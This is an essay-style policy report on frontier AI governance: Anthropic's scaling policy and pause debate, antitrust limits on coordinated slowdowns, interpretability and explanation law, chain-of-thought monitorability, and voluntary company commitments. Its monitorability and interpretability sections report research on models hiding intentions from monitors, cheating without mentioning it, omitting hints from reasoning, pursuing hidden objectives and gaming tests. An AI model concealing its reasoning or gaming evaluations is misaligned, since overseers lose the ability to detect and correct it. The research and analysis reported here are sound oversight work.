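Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but this applies only while Anthropic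 believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors that have or will soon have such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Both situations will be rare, and Anthropic decides whether it is in one of them. "Highly capable" here means roughly able to automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Clear evidence of a long lead is unlikely because several companies are close together at the frontier. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

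*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic's defence against the charge of breach is that it had not yet faced the situation in which it would have to stop while rivals moved ahead, so it withdrew the rule before the rule required it to stop. The withdrawal is still damaging, because people who rely on a stopping rule need it most when stopping would set the company back.

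Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively, then became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since admitting to such risks in a report will cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. They also expect other companies to use the change as an excuse. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That preference is reasonable if those are the only two options, though an independent evaluator with the power to decide when a threshold had been crossed would have dealt with the ambiguity and the bad incentive without giving up the rule.

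The old policy probably had some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which were activated in May 2025. Anthropic is judging itself here, and it might have built the filters anyway to avoid a scandal. Still, engineers who know that a launch depends on a safeguard have a good reason to finish it.

### Would a pause help less careful rivals?

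Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over research, standards and law. The world may then be more dangerous than if nobody had stopped. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same argument applies to any promise to put safety first that slows development.

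A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose that the overall danger depends only on who first builds some very powerful system:

total risk = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the chance that the careful company gets there first, a is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and b is the chance of catastrophe if a rival does. Suppose q is 60%, a is 2%, and b is 10%. The total risk is then 5.2%. If a pause for safety work halved a to 1% but also reduced q to 30%, the total would rise to 7.3%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic relies on the same reasoning.

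The conclusion depends heavily on how much ground a company loses by pausing. In this example, pausing lowers the total risk as long as the careful company keeps at least a 54% chance of being first. A careful company in the lead can therefore accept some delay, which is the idea behind Anthropic's remaining promise to wait when it is well ahead. OpenAI stopped training its latest models twice in three months in 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The second pause began days before the company unveiled a large set of new products, so a company can still sell what it already has while training is halted. But OpenAI chose when to stop and promised to resume once it was "confident" in additional safeguards, so the pauses are poor evidence of how far a long, compulsory one would set a company back.

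The argument also assumes rivals are much less careful. If their risk in the example were below 3% instead of 10%, the pause would make the world safer even though it halved the careful company's chance of being first. Every company has an interest in believing its competitors are reckless, and few have good evidence about what happens in their laboratories. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was leading it and preparing to go public.

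Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have led others to act. In the model, if rivals responded by cutting their risk from 10% to 6%, the total risk after the pause would be 4.5%, lower than at the start. Nobody knows whether rivals would respond this way, and they might equally treat the pause as an opportunity.

Governments make the same argument about other countries. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. He had agreed that same week with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

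If nobody can slow down alone, the natural remedy is for everyone to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September, had already proposed this. Amodei was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

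The plan fits the reasoning behind Anthropic's February decision better than it may seem to, since he still did not promise to slow down alone. The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan, because they could confirm to each company that its rivals had slowed down too. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's reasoning also commits it to press harder for regulation, which the November proposals partly do.

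### The legal risk of slowing down together

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking American antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They seek to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely on the day of the essay, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly approved of it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

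The suit's obvious weakness is that antitrust law forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and public praise for a proposal is not necessarily an agreement. A company may slow down on its own for any reason. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, and OpenAI's product launch less than two weeks later weakens any claim that progress had slowed.

A real agreement would be much harder to defend, even with the best of motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred American engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A shared testing standard would be easier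 to defend, because judges usually weigh the benefits of such a standard against its harm to competition.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. That may be true of exchanging safety methods, but an agreement on the speed of development would carry a serious risk, since successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, private customers could still sue, so a useful waiver would need a basis in statute.

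The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together. The companies can therefore campaign jointly for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, but they could be liable if they agreed to follow such a limit before Congress enacted it.

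## Requirements to make AI systems interpretable

A company that promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous must be able to tell when that happens. Anthropic gave up such a promise partly because its tests produced ambiguous results. Interpretability research might supply better evidence. It tries to explain a model's outputs by studying the billions of numbers inside the model that turn a question into an answer.

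Laws and plans that call for understandable AI often mean explainability, technical documentation or readable reasoning rather than interpretability. An explainability duty requires a firm to give reasons to a person affected by an automated decision. Technical documentation records how a developer built and tested a model. Readable reasoning is the "chain of thought" that many recent models write in ordinary language before they answer, which a person or another program can read.

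### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank in Lyon for a €15,000 loan. A language model that the bank bought from a developer reads her application and bank statements and recommends a refusal. The bank relies on that recommendation and refuses the loan.

| Kind of understanding | What it would look like here | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The developer's researchers trace the internal steps that led to the refusal | Any explanation to the applicant |
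| Explanation | A letter tells her that her debts are too high for her income | Any knowledge of how the model works |
| Documentation | A file describes the model's training, tests and known weaknesses | The reason for this refusal |
| Readable reasoning | The model writes a page of notes on her finances | Influences that the notes leave out |

The bank could write an accurate letter without understanding the model's internals, by resubmitting the application with smaller debts and checking whether the model approved it. The developer could keep a perfect technical file even if the applicant received only a form letter.

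The model's notes could also mislead everyone. Suppose they mention only her debts, but the bank reruns the application 100 times with a wealthier postcode and gets 60 approvals instead of 20 (the figures are invented). The bank has shown that the postcode matters without looking inside the model. Interpretability research might also show how the postcode affects the decision and whether the model treats other signs of wealth the same way.

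### What the texts ask for

| Text | Operative words | Who must act | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Launch a technology development program" | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | A research programme |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "right to obtain" explanations | The organisation using the system | Reasons for one decision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Prepare and carry out a plan for explanations | Businesses offering "high-impact" AI | Explanations, as far as technically feasible |
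| EU AI Act, Article 53 | "draw up and keep up-to-date" | Developers of general-purpose models | A technical file |
| EU code of practice | "implement" safety mitigations | Developers that sign | Safeguards appropriate to the risk |

Article 86 of the AI Act would help the woman in Lyon, since the Act lists credit assessment among its high-risk uses. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, she could obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The bank, not the developer, must provide them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. A letter that only reported a high risk score would not meet that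 standard.

The right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, was designed partly to postpone the act's high-risk duties, so a bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until the rules that classify its system as high-risk apply.

In any case, she could also use EU data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reported that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice read this as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025 the court largely agreed, in a case about a phone company that refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that providing a complicated formula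 was not enough. They suggested that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome, which the bank learns by resubmitting the application.

South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, also treats loan screening as high-impact. It requires businesses, where technically feasible, to explain the result and the main criteria behind it, and to give an outline of the training data. The feasibility condition protects a firm whose model nobody can explain, so the firm has little reason to choose one that is easier to explain.

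The AI Act's documentation duty comes closest to addressing a model's internals in an annex, which requires the technical file to cover "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Read literally, this would require a developer to explain billions of individual numbers, but the phrase appears among items on design choices, and "as applicable" lets developers argue that the requirement doesn't apply to them. Other articles require that people using high-risk systems can interpret the output, which also falls far short of understanding how the system produced it. The EU code of practice mentions "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", but only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

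No law in force appears to require developers to understand their models' internals, so a developer can comply with all these texts while knowing little about how its model works inside.

### What the American funding promise produced

The US AI Action Plan makes no such demand of companies either. It acknowledges that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (quoted in Breaking Defense, a military news site), and responds mainly by promising research. Besides the DARPA programme, it promises to include interpretability in a new national plan for AI research and development, which the research institute IAPS welcomed.

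Inclusion in that plan would not by itself provide any funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* explains that the White House budget office would have to tell agencies to follow the plan's priorities, the agencies would have to request the money, and Congress would have to appropriate it. The memorandum also called for research agreements with AI companies and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing. For instance, an agency could add $2 million to the assessed cost of an opaque system priced at $10 million, so that a more interpretable rival at $11 million would win. The $2 million would be difficult to justify because, as the memorandum acknowledges, ranking systems by interpretability is currently hard.

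DARPA launched its programme. It held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. In June, eleven months after the Action Plan, it announced AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF). In its announcement, the NSF described 15 research challenges for universities in interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, and promised a forum that summer to fund and manage the projects.

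DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses. The funding was modest, as DARPA had told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the portal the company runs for the programme, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, with computing on top. Ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million, and only part of that would go to interpretability.

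In late August, after the first round had closed to applications, the portal listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a revised list of nine challenges for the second round, two of them on interpretability, and named no winners from the first. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the government had therefore done what the sentence literally asked, but did not yet have research results. That is not especially slow for a new federal research programme, though AI companies replace their leading models several times in that time.

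### What researchers can see inside a model

Companies have done much of the best-known interpretability work themselves. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way of tracing the steps inside one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, then followed how one internal concept activated another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but did not match the steps the researchers had traced.

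The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. That success rate is impressive for a young science, but far too low for certifying a model.

Another Anthropic experiment in 2025 tested whether such tools can uncover something a developer would want to know. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This result is a good argument for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because searching the training data also helped the successful teams.

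Google DeepMind researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. In early 2025 they reported that a much simpler technique was better at spotting harmful intent in users' requests, and they shifted effort away from sparse autoencoders.

These experiments used models much weaker than current ones. DARPA's more recent *AI Forge* (2026), the report that set the programme's challenges, states that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and that many offer only correlations. In the loan case, researchers might find an internal feature that becomes active whenever the input is about debt. To show that the feature caused the refusal, they would have to suppress it and check whether the recommendation changed. To predict the model's behaviour, they would also need to know whether the feature works the same way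 for other applicants. DARPA wants this kind of causal evidence for military use, and describes the research that could supply it as promising foundations.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Examining readable reasoning takes much less work than examining a model's internals. A monitor, often another AI model, can check the reasoning and block an action before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for the wider property of how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

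A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. The postcode in the loan case could likewise affect the decision without being mentioned.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes up an earlier argument that developers have monitorable reasoning "due to good fortune rather than inevitability", and lists several ways they could lose it. A grader may accidentally see the reasoning and reward the model for making it look good. New designs may let models reason in internal numbers instead of words. Pressure from a monitor can also lead a model to hide its intentions. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for writing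 about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A law that punished developers for suspicious reasoning could easily have the same effect on their models.

The British institute had warned of such losses in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then reported the institute's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning and could better control what their reasoning revealed when told to, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

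Customers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. *Beyond Training* found that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the full text. Anthropic offered a summary or fuller display for some models but omitted the reasoning by default for its most capable ones. Companies have commercial reasons for this, since rivals could train their own models on the full text. The bank in Lyon might therefore be unable to read the reasoning behind its own refusals, and a right to an explanation from the bank would not give the bank that access.

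### Can a law demand what science cannot deliver?

Opponents of an interpretability mandate can appeal to the old legal principle that the law should not compel the impossible. No developer can fully explain how its best model works, so a law requiring a full explanation would ban all such models or, if regulators read it loosely, produce paperwork. That paperwork could mislead people. DARPA warns that automated explanations may become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much, and a developer that needs an explanation to stay in business has a strong incentive to accept a fluent one even if it is inaccurate.

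The science is also unlikely to catch up soon. The Federation of American Scientists cited a 2025 estimate by Amodei that it could take five to ten years to reliably understand model internals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, acknowledged more generally that the science of trustworthy AI did not yet cover all the risks.

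But legislators have sometimes required technology that did not yet exist, and industry has then developed it. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years. Carmakers said they could not comply, and regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times. Still, most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and cars eventually met standards close to the original ones.

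That precedent helps less than it seems to, because officials could measure exhaust and knew what a 90% reduction was before anyone knew how to achieve it. No accepted test can show that a developer understands 90% of its model, and there is no agreement on what that would mean. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the national standards institute, NIST, could start developing metrics, but calls the idea "potentially premature". Until such metrics exist, a regulator could not check whether a developer had met a deadline for understanding its model.

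The argument from impossibility therefore holds against a duty to understand a model, but not against several lesser duties. A law could require effort, for instance by making developers apply the best available interpretability methods to each new frontier model and keep the results. French law has long distinguished an obligation to use proper means from an obligation to achieve a result. A surgeon, for example, normally owes the patient competent work but does not guarantee a cure. Developers could respond to such a rule by running a few superficial analyses and filing them, so inspectors would need to know the field well enough to recognise a token effort.

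Reporting is easier to enforce. The Federation suggests that companies could disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers a more detailed scheme for readable reasoning. It divides monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators show trouble, the earliest unmet condition shows where monitoring first failed. A developer could publish these indicators for every new model without claiming to understand its internals, and a decline from one model to the next would be visible even if nobody knew the cause. Someone other than the developer would still have to verify the figures.

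The most demanding alternative is a condition on release or use. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that more capable AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A law could implement this by letting a developer release a less monitorable model only with a substitute safeguard, such as tighter limits on what the model can do without human approval. A duty to understand a model may be impossible to meet, but a developer could always comply with this condition by continuing to sell the old model. Compliance could be expensive, especially if monitorability declines as models improve.

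Good behaviour in tests may not be enough, since capable AI agents can, as DARPA notes, learn that they are in a test and game it. Medicines cannot do this, so regulators can approve one whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that it is safe and effective. Where an AI system might game its tests, evidence from its internals or its reasoning is more useful than repeating the same tests.

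Lenders in the United States already face a similar requirement. Since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders could not use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give those reasons. A bank that cannot find the reasons has to use a different model, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. The rule works because every refused applicant is owed an explanation, but nobody is in that position when a developer uses a research model only inside its own laboratory.

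## Voluntary commitments made to governments

A government can ask AI developers to promise to test their models and report the results, even where no law requires them to. Officials and companies agree on a text, and the government publishes it with the companies' names. The process does not require a legislative vote or involve a signed contract.

Companies have good reasons to make voluntary commitments. A company that appears beside a president gets credit for acting responsibly before it has done anything new. It also keeps control of the details, and it may hope that officials will be less eager to legislate. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies can try different ways of keeping a voluntary promise and use one approach in countries with different legal systems.

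### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concern safety. Companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and they would work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another. Under two more, on security, companies would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, meant to earn public trust, cover ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

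The promises about particular models covered less than the publicity suggested. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this allowed a company to release a model that only matched GPT-4 without red-teaming it or publishing a report. In September the White House changed the promises to cover models more powerful than the same company's best. This version also applies to companies behind the frontier, but a company can still release a weaker model without a report. The September text also softened the red-teaming promise by requiring companies to give attention to each listed danger, such as help with biological weapons, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

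The White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations. They were to lapse once regulation covered the same issues, but the text does not specify which government's regulation counts or who decides. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has already ended its promise to publish safety reports. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the promises in place.

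### Thirty yes-or-no questions

To check whether companies had kept these promises, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. For the commitment on societal risks, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got one point for each yes and none for each no.

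The researchers accepted only evidence that companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the 117 on which they disagreed. The paper attributes these disagreements largely to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

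The average score was 53.3%, and no company got full marks.

| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | |

(The scores come from the paper's detailed score sheet. Its text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, which does not fit the averages.)

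The gap between the July and September signatories is large, but joining early probably did not cause it. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring date, and the researchers suspect that the July companies' business already fitted the commitments better. Inflection joined in July but scored no better than Adobe, a September signatory. The other six July companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, so the study cannot separate the effect of joining early from that of belonging to the forum or being a large developer of frontier models.

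Scores were highest for identifying AI-generated content, at 92%, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial incentive to do. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams.

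Companies did worst on securing model weights. The paper's abstract reports an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, while its results section gives an average of 22.9%. The averages differ because the detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, since, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. That scoring produces the 22.9% average and leaves ten companies at zero, while counting Palantir as zero produces the abstract's figures. No company satisfied all three indicators without default marks. The indicators cover secure storage, limits on staff access and a programme to detect insider threats.

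### Does silence hide compliance?

A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and would still receive a zero in the study, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so for the other seven commitments the study partly measures disclosure that the companies had not promised.

Salesforce, for example, disclosed 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because nothing showed that they covered the dangers in the commitment. Adobe lost the same point for a similar reason. Either company may still have done what it promised.

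The objection that companies may have complied without disclosing it does not apply to the commitment on public reporting, because a company that publishes nothing has not reported. Companies averaged 64% on that commitment, higher than on most of the others. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. A few of the others may be excused because their flagship models fell outside the commitment's narrow scope.

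Secrecy is a better excuse for the low scores on weight security, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators with public information. OpenAI, for instance, described a system that controls which staff can access sensitive resources, including weights. The other companies could probably have published something equally general without much risk.

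The method can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers relied on companies' descriptions of themselves and credited any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A perfect score would not show that the promises changed what a company did. For example, Salesforce earned its point on protecting children with a document from 2019, four years before it made its promise to the White House. The researchers recommend that companies report on each commitment after six months, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic already publishes a page that matches its promises to its actions.

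### The Seoul promise not to build

Companies made a much stronger promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed with the British and South Korean governments to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

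The strength of the promise not to build depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself. According to the full text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. But the introduction describes all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with this promise, as "approaches" that "may evolve". A company that changes its approach must publicly explain why, so it could argue that it may weaken even the promise not to build if it does so openly. Anthropic gave public reasons when it dropped its own pause commitment in 2026.

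The promise to publish a framework was easier to check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, included frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies by March 2025, counting a draft from xAI. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also judged the contents and found that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

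Missing the deadline had few visible consequences. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that xAI had set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for its final framework and missed that too. xAI published the framework later. In December 2025, METR still listed the same four original signatories as having no framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management group SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54%, so there was room to improve even if standards from much older industries are too demanding for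 AI.

The findings on thresholds bear directly on the Seoul promise. All the companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This would make it very hard for an outsider to prove that a company should have stopped.

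Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Suppose three companies each promise to add no serious risk beyond what already exists. If one of them releases a model with weak safeguards, the other two can lower theirs to match without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards across the industry could weaken this way.

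### Google's missing report

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The release did not include a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this violated Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

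In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

Google and the lawmakers disagreed partly about when a model counts as deployed. Google published its safety information weeks late if a public preview counts as deployment, but perhaps not late at all if only the final version does. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports on a model. The lawmakers implicitly conceded this gap when they asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible.

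The critics had a better argument about outside testing. Signatories at Seoul promised to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing their models, "if at all". PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* reports that Google's card first omitted external testers and then, from 28 April, mentioned them without naming them. Google did not say whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked. A company could comply by saying that no government had tested its model, so Google had little excuse for not answering. Google later confirmed that it had not given the model to the British institute until after the March release. This delay was not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text calls for companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate".

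At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024.

OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". That is consistent with the wording of the White House and Seoul commitments. Both concentrate on the most powerful models, and GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models on many benchmarks.

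No official body was responsible for ruling on these disputes. Lawmakers, campaigners and journalists could embarrass Google, which may have led it to release its reports sooner, but they could not obtain its test records.

### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rated nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts gave the grades, which the institute averaged. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 where an A is 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index's highest grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-.

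The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework more than two years after the Seoul summit, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

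These judgements come from people with strong views. Several reviewers share the institute's concern about catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their model weights openly, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why the framework Mistral promised at Seoul is missing.

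Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did well in both this index and the White House study. That agreement offers limited reassurance because both rely largely on what companies choose to publish, so a company with good documents but poor practices could do well in both.

### From promise to law

California and New York have passed laws that make the voluntary safety framework a legal requirement. In the EU, providers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its code of practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

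The voluntary commitments did not cause all the legislation that followed them, because some of it was already under way. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the first White House commitments. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. The EU would very probably have regulated these models without either set of commitments.

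The promises probably influenced what the rules require. By the time experts finished the EU code in July 2025, most leading developers had published frameworks with danger thresholds and matching safeguards, and the code uses the same basic design. In California, the findings in SB 53 describe such frameworks as an established industry practice but add that not all developers report enough. The legislature thus used both the companies' promises and their uneven performance as reasons to legislate. A company also can't easily call a duty unworkable after saying publicly that it already does the same thing voluntarily.

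Even in California, though, the wish to regulate did not depend on the Seoul summit, since a state senator had introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047, three months earlier, in February 2024. The bill would also have required developers to write safety protocols. A few companies had already published frameworks by then, and those may have influenced the bill, but concern about the technology would explain it equally well.

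Voluntary commitments do not reliably lead to laws. Congress has not enacted a general statute to replace the White House commitments, although their text described them as a first step. Canada issued a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, while parliament was considering an AI bill. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving only the code. The G7's code of October 2023 lists 11 commitments for developers. Wang and colleagues write that companies have not signed it as they signed national texts, but think it may still serve as the basis for a global agreement.

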